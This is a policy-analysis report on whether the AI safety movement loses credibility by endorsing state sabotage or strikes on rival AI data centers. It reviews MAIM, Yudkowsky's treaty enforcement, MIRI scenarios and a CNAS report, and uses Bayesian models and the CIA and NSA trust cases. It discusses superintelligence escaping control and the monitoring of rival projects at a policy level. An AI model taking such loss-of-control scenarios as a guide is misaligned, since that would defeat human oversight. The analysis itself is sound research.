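# What Endorsing State Sabotage of Rival AI Projects Could Cost the AI Safety Movement

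## What has been proposed, and who backs it

The AI safety movement is a loose network of researchers, institutes, funders and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. It has no single spokesperson. Its people work in large AI companies, universities, and nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, founded in 2000. Much of their concern is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Many of them think that companies may build it within years and that nobody yet knows how to control it.

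Since 2023, a few prominent members of the AI safety movement have argued that governments should be able to disable a dangerous AI project in another country, or should threaten to do so. This is usually called sabotage. The term covers any deliberate disruption by a state of an AI project run by another state or a foreign company, from a covert cyberattack to a bombing raid (which strategists call a kinetic strike). Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, but no government has publicly admitted to attacking a data center to stop superintelligence.

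If the AI safety movement endorses state sabotage of rival AI projects, it could lose the trust of people whose help it needs, including foreign scientists, AI ethics researchers, civil liberties groups and the wider public. It could also tie its safety goals to a drive for national dominance that it cannot steer. Nobody has directly measured either effect. The endorsements themselves are much easier to establish because the texts are public, and they differ from one another more than the headlines suggest.

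### Why a rival's project frightens people

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, sort the dangers of advanced AI into loss of control, misuse by malicious people, war between great powers, and a lock-in of bad values or regimes, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship. Both work on MIRI's technical governance team, and they regard loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. On that view, it hardly matters which country builds it, because a system that escapes its makers is equally deadly in Shanghai or California.

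One can also fear the opposite, that the project works and its owners stay in control. A state with an obedient superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals' armies or dictate terms without fighting. In that case, it matters a great deal which state builds it.

Most people who take sabotage seriously fear both loss of control and a rival's victory to some degree, but the policies that follow depend on which fear is stronger. People who mainly fear loss of control have as much reason to oppose a race at home as one abroad, and to want their own government restrained too. For those who mainly fear a rival's victory, the obvious remedy is to win, and sabotage is a way to protect a lead. Either fear can lead to much the same published endorsement, so it matters what else the endorser asks for.

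### Superintelligence Strategy

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, makes the fullest case for threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A shorter version, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety movement discusses its ideas.

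Their argument starts from the claim that a state racing for superintelligence endangers every other state, because it could lose control of its AI and harm everyone, or keep control and threaten the survival of its peers. Rivals who understand this have a motive to stop the project before it finishes. They also have the means, since training a frontier model takes a large, power-hungry data center that is hard to hide or protect. Their hope is that a government will hold back if it expects sabotage to make its project fail, since it would then gain little by racing.

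The means escalate from espionage to covert operations that degrade a rival's training runs, and then to open cyberattacks. Hendrycks and his co-authors think kinetic strikes on data centers are probably unnecessary, but they write that some leaders may contemplate them if these measures fail. The most extreme step is wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

The nuclear analogy is loose on timing, which matters for the rest of this report. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to act beforehand, based on what its intelligence services believe about an unfinished project. Bombing the project would therefore be a preventive strike, an attack made to stop a future threat before any attack by the other side is under way. A purely digital attack would also be preventive.

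MAIM is also mutual, which American readers can easily miss, and its reasoning applies to any pair of rivals. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), works through an example in which the United States leads and China does the sabotaging. An American who sincerely endorses MAIM accepts that China may threaten American data centers too, and that this may be a good thing.

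To keep the standoff stable, the paper recommends that states spell out their escalation ladders in advance, place data centers far from cities and let each other see some of what goes on inside them. It also recommends that states expand the range of cyberattacks they could use to disable threatening projects. Whether the arrangement would hold is much disputed, largely because people disagree about how well one state can monitor another's projects.

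The strategy combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Under nonproliferation, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. That means tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) from theft, and building safeguards into AI systems. Under competitiveness, they want states to strengthen their economies and militaries through AI, including by investing in domestic chip factories and creating a legal framework for AI agents.

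The competitiveness and deterrence parts of *Superintelligence Strategy* are in tension. Under the first, a state should build up its AI industry as fast as it usefully can, but under the second, rivals may sabotage an industry that gets too far ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* reconciles them by distinguishing ordinary competition from an aggressive bid for unilateral dominance, which alone would justify sabotage. Much then depends on how the two are told apart, and a large data center looks much the same from the outside in either case.

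### Whether the paper advocates attacks

Critics charged that Hendrycks and his co-authors were calling for attacks on foreign AI projects. The paper answers that MAIM describes the situation the AI superpowers are already in. It argues that states can sabotage each other's projects today and will have reason to, so a sensible policy accepts this and tries to make it less dangerous.

In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, states that want to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects." In the corresponding passage of the full paper, states "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence." The second wording is narrower, because the target must be destabilizing and the act is a threat, but it weakens the charge less than it seems to. A threat deters only if the other side believes it, so whoever recommends the threat also recommends that a government be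 ready to carry it out, or at least be able to convince others that it is.

IAPS found that several responses to the paper confused two conclusions, which it calls descriptive and normative MAIM. Descriptive MAIM is the forecast that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, because threats or acts of sabotage will prevent it. Normative MAIM is the recommendation that people who want a good outcome should try to get the United States and China to raise their capabilities slowly and together under a continuing threat of sabotage, because that is the safest likely path. IAPS reads the original paper as defending both.

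The answer "we are only describing" seems to cover only half of the paper. An early commenter under *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* complained that it kept presenting things its authors wanted as inevitable while also arguing that they were good ideas, as if to produce a self-fulfilling prophecy. The same commenter welcomed its candor about strikes on data centers, which others had not discussed. This is one person's reaction on a friendly forum, so it is weak evidence about wider audiences, but the ambiguity bothered at least one reader who already shared the paper's concerns.

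The center's advocacy arm presented the paper with far less reserve. In the CAIS Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*, the fund's executive director, Varun Krovi, said the work "is not a theoretical exercise; it's a call to action," and that policymakers must carry out the strategy. His three reasons were American leadership, the benefits AI could bring, and a good future for the whole world. The statement then summarizes the competitiveness part of the strategy, giving its purpose as keeping the United States a leader in AI.

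So the paper reached policymakers through this channel largely as a plan for keeping one state ahead, although its central threat applies to any state that bids for dominance. The two positions don't flatly contradict each other, since a country can lead without dominating, and an American lobbying group addressing American officials will naturally talk about American interests. The statement's short account of MAIM does cover the United States, because it describes sabotage as a threat to any state that aggressively pursues dominance. But it leaves officials to infer that American projects could be targets.

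### Five degrees of endorsement

"Endorsing sabotage" can mean quite different things, and an audience that objects to one may tolerate another. It helps to separate five degrees:

1. Predicting it. The speaker expects states to sabotage rival AI projects and takes no view on whether they should.
2. Calling it stabilizing. The speaker thinks a standing threat of sabotage makes the world safer than the likely alternatives.
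3. Urging states to build the capability. The speaker wants governments to develop, declare or rehearse the means.
4. Accepting force to uphold a treaty. The speaker wants an international ban on dangerous AI and would have states attack a project that defies it.
5. Urging use now. The speaker wants a government to attack an existing project today.

Descriptive MAIM, as IAPS states it, is the clearest example of prediction, though the prediction fails if rivals don't grasp what superintelligence would mean, if a project can stay secret, or if a rival thinks it can win the race itself. Normative MAIM belongs to the second degree. *Superintelligence Strategy* defends both versions and also reaches the third degree by calling on states to expand their cyberattack options. Krovi's call for policymakers to act on the strategy belongs to the third degree too.

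The best-known example of the fourth degree came before MAIM. In March 2023 an open letter asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *Time* that this was too little and called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and a shrinking cap on the computing power anyone could use. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, Yudkowsky wrote, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. Yudkowsky also accepted some risk of nuclear exchange. Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied that the proposal was for conventional attacks, which states should be prepared to carry out even against a country that threatened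 nuclear retaliation.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, repeated the position in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They propose a treaty that would allow large numbers of advanced chips to operate only in monitored facilities. If a state insisted on building an unmonitored data center, the others would first tell it that they feared for their lives and give it a chance to stop. If it went ahead, they would destroy the site by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional bombing.

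Yudkowsky and Soares say outright that states should strike, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors say that some leaders may contemplate it. But their position is less nationalist than MAIM, because the ban binds the speaker's own country first and lets no nation keep a lead. They would also reject the goal of normative MAIM, which is for the United States and China to move toward superintelligence together at a careful pace, because they want nobody to move toward it at all. The list is therefore ordered by how openly each speaker takes responsibility for force, not by how nationalist the speaker is.

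"Upholding a treaty" may also be too strong a description. The *Time* article's proposal applies to countries outside the agreement, and a state that never signed has broken no promise. Under the UN Charter, force is generally lawful only in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval, and the countries most able to build superintelligence include permanent members, which can veto that approval. A defender could reply that stopping a project that might kill everyone is self-defense for everyone. That argument is serious, but it is the general argument for preventive strikes, and the treaty adds less to it than the phrase suggests.

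No prominent person or organization in the movement is on record as urging a government to attack an existing AI project now. Everyone named above attaches a condition, either a bid for dominance or the breach of a ban that doesn't yet exist. That condition separates them from the fifth degree, but less so the sooner they expect it to be met. Someone who expects a bid for superintelligence in two years is asking officials to prepare for a decision they may face in the current presidential term.

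### MIRI's "Threat of Sabotage"

In an analysis from the institute that employs Yudkowsky and Soares, Barnett and Scher discuss sabotage without endorsing it. They describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and list about 400 related research questions. They prefer an "Off Switch," the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, leading to an agreed worldwide Halt. In a "US National Project," the US government races to build superintelligence and tries to control AI development worldwide. "Light-Touch" is roughly the present situation, with companies in charge and governments mostly watching. In "Threat of Sabotage," which is close to MAIM, AI progress stays slow because countries threaten to interfere with each other's projects and sometimes do.

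They then rate the level of each danger in every scenario. The ratings are the two researchers' own judgments and are not based on a model or survey.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

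Threat of Sabotage rates better than a national race on loss of control and lock-in, and equally badly on war. Barnett and Scher list its advantages as slowing AI down and needing little cooperation, and its drawbacks as escalation and doubtful stability. To be stable, it would need security at the leading projects to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and thieves, yet weak enough for rival governments to monitor and damage the projects. Today's training runs, which use many thousands of chips, may allow for that, but a change in how companies build AI could make it impossible, and nobody can predict when.

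Barnett and Scher call thinking about this scenario "nascent" and want more of it, particularly on how to get from mutual threats to a verified agreement, but they don't recommend the scenario itself. They say every path except the Off Switch and Halt appears to carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Their favored path is less peaceful than its row in the table suggests. The table's "Low" rating for war holds if the major powers agree to the Halt and stick to it, but an Off Switch includes the ability to enforce restrictions where necessary, and Yudkowsky and Soares have described what enforcement could involve.

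### The CNAS report

The most widely noticed recent discussion of strikes came from outside the movement, in *Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27, 2026, by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank in Washington. Its author is Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration security official. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at human level across a wide range of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. Stokes assumes a world where AGI is imminent or already exists, without forecasting one, and uses what the report calls "informed speculation" about how the United States and China would behave there.

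Its executive summary ends with nine recommendations for American policymakers, none of which calls for bombing. Two concern sabotage or related actions. One is for the government to run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and the other is for it to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. Others include diplomatic channels with China on AI, better tracking of progress toward AGI, and programs to cushion its effects on society. Stokes notes that the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up further talks.

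The body of the report lists sabotage and strikes among the options for a state that has fallen behind. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that such a state could try to sabotage the leader's systems through "physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations," and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation." The report ranks military strikes as the most dangerous option and the one most likely to end in war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on a French technology site. Stokes nonetheless wants the government to consider them, including preventive strikes before China reaches AGI. At an online event a week after publication, Stokes said that agencies such as the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start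 working out what intelligence would justify them.

On the scale above, this is a cautious form of the third degree, since Stokes asks the government to study and rehearse a capability it largely has. Unlike MAIM, which exposes both powers to sabotage, Stokes's exercise concerns only what Washington might do to Beijing. The report lists loss of control as one of five ways AGI could shift the balance of power between the two countries, but the exercise is about how to keep China from reaching AGI first.

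The report's own findings make a strike look harder to justify. Stokes concludes that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, and might fail. Stokes also finds that AGI is not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. If both are true, winning the race would matter less than its advocates assume, and China is less committed to winning it. Headlines in Hong Kong and the West led with the bombing of data centers and included little of this.

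## How an endorsement changes what audiences believe

Suppose a researcher in the AI safety movement says that a foreign AI project is dangerous and must stop. Few listeners can check the claim. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and experts disagree about how one would behave, so most people judge the claim by what they think of the speaker. Listeners in the country that runs the project have an extra reason to doubt it, because a competitor who only wanted to win would say the same thing.

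Credibility here means an audience's belief that a speaker is competent and honest about its reasons. Endorsing sabotage gives an audience little evidence about the speaker's competence but some evidence about its reasons, because people who care about safety and people who care about national advantage probably endorse sabotage at different rates.

### One endorsement, two audiences

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief that a piece of evidence justifies. Let S mean that the speaker's motive is safety, A that it is advantage, and E that the speaker backs sabotage. With the vertical bar read as "given," the rule is:

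P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) ÷ [P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | A) × P(A)]

The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has asked foreign scientists for their estimates. A foreign scientist might start out thinking there is a 70% chance that a speaker is motivated by safety and a 30% chance that the motive is advantage. The scientist also thinks 20% of safety-minded speakers would back sabotage, compared with 60% of advantage-seekers. Out of 100 such speakers, 14 of the 70 safety-minded ones and 18 of the 30 advantage-seekers would back it. Only 14 of the 32 endorsers are safety-minded, so when a speaker endorses sabotage, the scientist's belief that the motive is safety falls from 70% to about 44%.

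The fall comes entirely from the ratio between the two rates and doesn't require the scientist to be hostile or careless. If the scientist thought that 2% of safety-minded speakers and 6% of advantage-seekers would back sabotage, the answer would be the same.

The rule also applies to people who reject sabotage. Of the 68 speakers who don't back it, 56 are safety-minded, so when an audience sees someone consider the idea and reject it, its estimate that the person is safety-minded should rise to about 82%. Silence is weaker evidence, since most people never get asked.

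A defense official who has heard many warnings about AI may react in the opposite way. The official is only 30% sure that this speaker takes the threat seriously, and expects 50% of serious speakers to endorse sabotage, compared with 10% of the others. Out of 100 such speakers, 15 serious ones and 7 others would endorse it, so an endorsement would raise the official's confidence to 15/22, or about 68%.

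The two listeners disagree because the scientist wants to know whose side the speaker is on, while the official wants to know whether the speaker sincerely fears superintelligence. Both could be right, since a person can fear superintelligence and also want their own country to build it first. A speaker can't easily address one audience without the other finding out, because a paper written for officials in Washington is online everywhere the same day. The later section on the case for accepting the costs covers how much the official's good opinion is worth.

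### What happens to the warning itself

The scientist then takes the warning less seriously because they doubt the motive behind it. The economists Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021) model this effect in the supplement to *In Vaccines We Trust?*, for a case from Pakistan described below. In their model, a messenger is either an honest person who passes on a private judgment that is usually right, or an ideologue who sends the same message whatever the facts. Listeners can't tell which, so they discount the message more when they think honesty is less likely.

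The same model fits the AI case. Suppose an honest speaker judges correctly 80% of the time whether a project is dangerous, while an advantage-seeker always calls the rival's project dangerous. A scientist who initially puts the chance of danger at 50%, and the chance that the speaker is honest at *q*, should raise the first estimate to (1 − 0.2*q*) ÷ (2 − *q*) after hearing the warning. That is 80% with full trust, about 66% with trust at 70%, and about 58% with trust at 44%. In this example, endorsing sabotage removes about half of the warning's effect on the scientist.

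### Which assumptions carry the result

All the rates above are invented, so it is worth seeing what happens when they change.

| Listener | Belief before | Chance of backing sabotage if the speaker is sincere | Chance if not | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign scientist, as above | 70% | 20% | 60% | 44% |
| Foreign scientist who thinks fear alone leads many people to back sabotage | 70% | 40% | 50% | 65% |
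| Foreign scientist who hears that the threat covers the speaker's own country | 70% | 20% | 10% | 82% |
| Defense official, as above | 30% | 50% | 10% | 68% |

The second row is the best reply to the worry about credibility. If foreign scientists already expect a frightened person to want dangerous projects stopped by any means, they learn little from an endorsement, and the movement loses little credibility. The loss therefore depends on how surprised they would be to hear a sincere safety advocate back sabotage, which nobody has measured.

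The third row is roughly MAIM as originally proposed. Few people who just want their country to win would invite a rival to sabotage its data centers, so a speaker who accepts sabotage in both directions should gain a scientist's trust. But the scientist has to hear about the mutual part and believe it. The CAIS Action Fund gave American leadership as its first reason when it introduced the paper to policymakers, and a foreign reader may doubt that any American who accepts mutual sabotage really expects American projects to be sabotaged.

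People don't do this arithmetic, and they often judge a source by whether it agrees with them. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann account for this by assuming that listeners trust a messenger more when they share its ideology. In the AI case, this would widen the gap between the audiences, because a scientist who already suspects the movement of serving Washington will easily see an endorsement as confirmation.

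### Why the rest of the movement pays

An outsider who hears that "AI safety people" want to bomb data centers can't easily tell which people hold that view. People close to the movement know that Hendrycks's deterrence scheme and Yudkowsky's treaty enforcement rest on different ideas, and that colleagues may accept neither. Most of the audiences whose help the movement needs are less familiar with it. The movement also has no spokesperson who could say with authority that only a faction holds the view.

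Guilt by association can be rational. Suppose the scientist thinks there is a 50% chance that people in the movement share one underlying motive, and otherwise judges each person separately. After the endorsement, the scientist's confidence in a second, silent member falls from 70% to about 57%, halfway to the endorser's new 44%. If the scientist knew the factions well, a shared motive would seem less likely and confidence in the silent member would fall less.

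Endorsing sabotage harms people in the movement who never agreed to the endorsement. The endorser chooses the words and may get an official's attention, while a colleague who runs a technical exchange with a foreign university loses some of the trust that the exchange depends on. Extreme members can also make a movement's moderates look more reasonable, an effect discussed with the evidence on public opinion.

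### Why taking it back may not help

A later disavowal is also evidence of the speaker's motives, but it is usually weak. When an endorsement draws criticism, sincere people may retract it because they have changed their minds, and advantage-seekers because it has become awkward. If the scientist expects a retraction from 70% of safety-minded endorsers and 60% of advantage-seekers, the scientist's belief that the speaker is safety-minded rises only from 44% to about 48%. To get back to 70%, the speaker would have to do something that safety-minded people are three times as likely to do as advantage-seekers.

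Campaigning for binding limits on one's own country's labs might show that an endorser is motivated by safety. If 60% of safety-minded endorsers and 15% of advantage-seekers would do that, the scientist's belief that the endorser is safety-minded rises to about 76%, higher than where it began. Yudkowsky and Soares already ask for such limits, which is one reason to expect their endorsement of strikes to lose them less of the scientist's trust than their blunt language suggests.

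Many people will change their beliefs because of an endorsement and never hear that its author withdrew it, since a retraction gets less attention than a headline about bombing data centers. In the Pakistan model, only a fraction of the population ever hears the second message. When the retraction comes from somebody else in the movement, the scientist must also decide whom that person speaks for.

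The points above are arguments, but researchers and journalists have documented what happened in two cases where people learned that a national security agency had used a trusted technical institution for its own ends.

### The CIA's vaccination ruse in Pakistan

In 2010 the CIA began to suspect that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad. It wanted to compare the DNA of the children there with that of bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who began giving hepatitis B vaccinations in the city in March 2011 with a team of junior health workers. The workers did not know what the campaign was for, and it remains unclear whether anyone obtained the children's DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and *The Guardian* exposed the ruse on July 11.

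The Pakistani Taliban had long told people that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilize Muslims. Now they could also cite a true story, and they stepped up their campaign against vaccination, calling health workers CIA spies.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann measured how this affected immunization, using a national household survey that recorded the vaccinations of 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. They counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the dose on a vaccination card. Most Pakistani children who get a first dose of polio vaccine get it within three months of birth. Parents of children born after July 2011 therefore decided knowing about the ruse, while parents of children born before March 2011 had mostly decided before it became known. The researchers excluded children born between those dates.

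A simple before-and-after comparison would mix up the ruse with everything else that changed in Pakistan that year. So they added a comparison across districts, using the share of votes that an alliance of Islamist parties won in 2008 as a proxy for sympathy with the Taliban. The method, known as difference-in-differences, asks whether vaccination fell further in districts with more Islamist support. In simplified form, they estimated:

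vaccinated = β × (born after the disclosure × Islamist support) + birth-month effect + district effect + controls

The coefficient β is the extra change in vaccination for each standard deviation of Islamist support. It was −5.8 percentage points for the first polio dose, against an average rate of 42%, and −5.4 points for both the measles vaccine and the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine. These are relative declines of 12% to 20%. Comparing districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support with those at the 10th gives a relative decline of 23% to 39%, the range Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann report in the abstract of the published version.

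Some of the study's checks bear on the credibility model. Before the disclosure, vaccination rates moved together in districts with more and less Islamist support, so the later gap is less likely to reflect an existing trend. The number of vaccination drives also changed similarly across districts, so parents seem to have refused vaccines that were still available. Parents in the more Islamist districts also used formal medicine less for sick children and relied more on traditional birth attendants. The decline in polio vaccination was about three percentage points larger for girls, whom the sterilization rumor singled out. Each additional standard deviation of Islamist support was also associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district, roughly double the average, although that estimate is based on only four years of data.

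A few people working for the CIA damaged the reputation of a whole profession, including the health workers whom Afridi had misled. As far as the researchers could tell, the vaccines used in the ruse were safe. But after learning about the motives of some vaccinators, parents in some districts came to distrust vaccines and doctors in general.

The design measures the gap between districts, so it can't detect a fall that was the same everywhere, which the birth-month effects would absorb. In districts with little Islamist support, vaccination by age looked much the same before and after, which suggests that the common fall was small and that the damage was concentrated among people already inclined to believe the worst.

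The study also can't fully separate the effect of the news from that of the propaganda. The declines were larger where fewer people followed or trusted mainstream media, which had covered the ruse widely, and where more people both supported the Taliban and got their news from religious leaders. This suggests that the Taliban's use of the story mattered more than the story itself. But the data on media habits come from a 2013 survey, and the exposure of the ruse could already have changed those habits. A cross-national study of 2003 to 2014, reported in Infection Control Today's *Islamist Insurgency Strongly Influences Where Polio Occurs* (2015), found a strong link between Islamist insurgency and polio only after 2011. That fits the same explanation, but also others, such as a reaction to counterinsurgency more broadly.

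An endorsement can do most of its damage to the AI safety movement by giving people who want to discredit the movement something to quote. Those people might be foreign governments that want to dismiss safety concerns as an American tactic, or companies that dislike regulation. Chinese commentators have already discussed strikes on data centers, and the next section covers what they said.

Trust partly recovered. The gap was smaller for children born after mid-2012 than for those born in the year after the disclosure. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggest that vaccinators won parents back by bringing in religious leaders who endorsed vaccines, an effort that began around then. The CIA's pledge to stop using vaccination programs as cover can't explain the start of the recovery, because the White House announced it only after the deans of twelve public health schools protested in January 2013.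 The most likely cause is reassurance from people the doubters already trusted.

### Dual_EC and the ciphers that ISO turned down

The second case involves a more comparable audience of technical experts who cooperate across borders. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, sets cryptographic standards that companies around the world use. American law requires it to consult the National Security Agency (NSA), which has great expertise in codes and whose job includes breaking them.

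In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers computers use to make secret keys. Anyone who can predict those numbers can defeat most of the encryption that depends on them. The NSA supplied the method's two public values, P and Q, and whoever picks these values can pick a pair that lets them predict the output. Researchers had pointed out this possible trapdoor in 2005, but NIST kept the method.

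In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA program to plant weaknesses in commercial encryption. Within days, NIST recommended against using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. It dropped the algorithm from its draft guidance in April 2014, citing both its own evaluation and the "lack of public confidence" (*NIST Removes Cryptography Algorithm from Random Number Generator Recommendations*, 2014). The final version, announced in 2015, also left it out.

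NIST's advisory committee asked outside experts what had gone wrong and published their assessments in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). One of them, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a trapdoor. He thought NIST had sincerely believed there was none, and that cryptographers generally accepted that it had acted in good faith. NIST's credibility still suffered, and Felten wrote that it "cannot be rebuilt overnight." In his view, accepting the NSA's values would have been a mistake even if the NSA had been honest, because the appearance of a trapdoor was enough to discourage people from using the standard.

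Another of the experts, Steven Lipner of Microsoft, traced suspicion of the NSA's influence on NIST back almost forty years. In the 1970s the NSA helped shape the Data Encryption Standard, and people worried about unexplained changes to the cipher's internal structure. Years later, cryptographers worked out that the changes protected it against an attack they had not known about when the changes were made. The NSA also wanted a shorter key, which did weaken the cipher. Critics had suspected both changes, and from outside they had no good way to tell which one was harmful.

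The effect on foreign experts showed up at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In 2014 the United States proposed two NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, designed for devices with little computing power. Drawing on emails and interviews with a dozen current and former delegates, Reuters reported that more than a dozen experts feared the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it could break them. iTnews carried the investigation as *NSA backs down in encryption row*. "I don't trust the designers," said the Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman, citing the Snowden documents. A German delegate, Christian Wenzel-Benner, asked how companies could be expected to rely on algorithms from a source that had compromised earlier ISO standards.

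Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported the ciphers Simon and Speck because nobody had broken them, yet he said that trust in US government participants was "now non-existent." So at least one expert could judge the work on its merits while distrusting its sponsors. He could do this because outsiders can attack a cipher and publish the results. A warning about a superintelligence that doesn't yet exist offers much less to test, so listeners have to rely more on what they think of the speaker, and a loss of trust should do more harm.

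The first national ballot went 15 to 8 in favor, one vote short of the required two-thirds. The Americans then dropped the smaller versions and circulated an explanation of the design, and a second ballot passed 15 to 7. Support slipped to 14 to 8 on a third ballot, and in April 2018 the working group cancelled the project. Of the sixteen countries present, eight voted to cancel, four voted to continue and four abstained. The working group said that experts did not understand the ciphers' security well enough and that the designers had refused requests for more information.

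This is weaker evidence than the Pakistan study. Nobody tested how people would have responded if a trusted agency had proposed the same ciphers, and some objections were technical ones that any designer might have faced, such as the lack of a clear need for new ciphers. Despite the resistance, ISO published standards in November 2018 for using both ciphers in radio-frequency identification tags, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. A different committee produced those standards, and ISO/IEC confirmed the Simon standard in April 2024.

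NIST's efforts to repair its reputation fit this account of when disavowals persuade people. Among other things, Felten suggested that NIST generate the values for any similar choice in public, by a procedure outsiders could check, rather than simply assure people of its honesty. A public procedure is convincing because an agency with something to hide would avoid it. NIST (2015) responded to its critics by changing how it develops standards and works with outside experts.

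### Where the comparisons fail

The CIA and NSA cases probably overstate the cost of an open endorsement. The CIA lied about the purpose of a vaccination campaign, and the NSA very probably hid a weakness in a standard that it presented as secure. Pakistani parents and foreign cryptographers learned that they could not tell an honest offer from a dishonest one, which is much more damaging than learning that somebody holds an alarming opinion. People who endorse MAIM or treaty strikes publish their reasons under their own names, so a foreign scientist who reads *Superintelligence Strategy* may dislike it without having been tricked. Both agencies had also acted, while the AI safety movement has only made arguments.

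An experiment on a different subject gives more direct evidence on this point. During the 2020 US presidential campaign, the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden. Zhang (2023), in *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19*, randomly assigned people to receive information about the endorsement or not. Each group had about 2,000 people, according to Semafor's *Nature discovers its 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden backfired* (2023). Among Trump supporters, learning of the endorsement sharply reduced trust in *Nature* and made them less likely to seek information about COVID-19 from it. It also reduced their trust in scientists in general, although scientists as a group had endorsed nobody.

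Papadopolous, Karatzas and Martin (2024) note in their reproduction of Zhang's study that the general loss of trust was considerably smaller than the loss of trust in *Nature* itself, as the example of the silent colleague predicts. They also note that the effects were larger among people who had thought *Nature* unlikely to endorse a candidate. This too fits Bayes' rule, since people learn little from news they already expected. If this pattern carries over, the movement's first endorsements of sabotage probably damage trust in it more than later ones will, at least among audiences that have been following it.

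Endorsing a candidate is very different from endorsing an attack on another country, and the participants were American voters who saw one message about one journal. But the experiment does show that openness doesn't prevent a loss of trust, because Trump supporters trusted both the journal and scientists less even though nobody had hidden anything from them. Biden supporters barely trusted *Nature* more, and most of their gains were not statistically significant. This is a reason not to assume that the movement will gain enough trust from the defense official to make up for what it loses with the scientist. The comparison is imperfect, because Biden supporters probably trusted *Nature* a good deal to begin with, whereas the official in the example started at 30% and had plenty of room to rise.

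## Foreign scientists

Outside the United States, the AI safety movement relies heavily on a small group of senior scientists and advisers who worry about advanced AI and whose governments listen to them. Its Chinese members matter most, because Chinese companies are the closest rivals to the American ones and a ban on superintelligence would mean little without Beijing's participation. Endorsing sabotage would also put them in the hardest position, because the laboratories under threat are their own country's.

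### What could be lost

In the late 2010s only a few Chinese scientists were concerned about AI safety. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) uses dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents to describe how that changed. In 2023 prominent Chinese figures took part in Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and some signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Singer and colleagues think this recognition abroad made AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though one ranked below economic growth.

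Some of the Chinese figures with the clearest public ties to the movement signed the extinction statement from the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, later recommended threats of sabotage.

Chinese and Western scientists have also met since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Signatories of the dialogues' statements include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In October 2025 Yao also signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Signatures like Yao's are valuable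 because Chinese officials can't easily dismiss him as an instrument of Washington.

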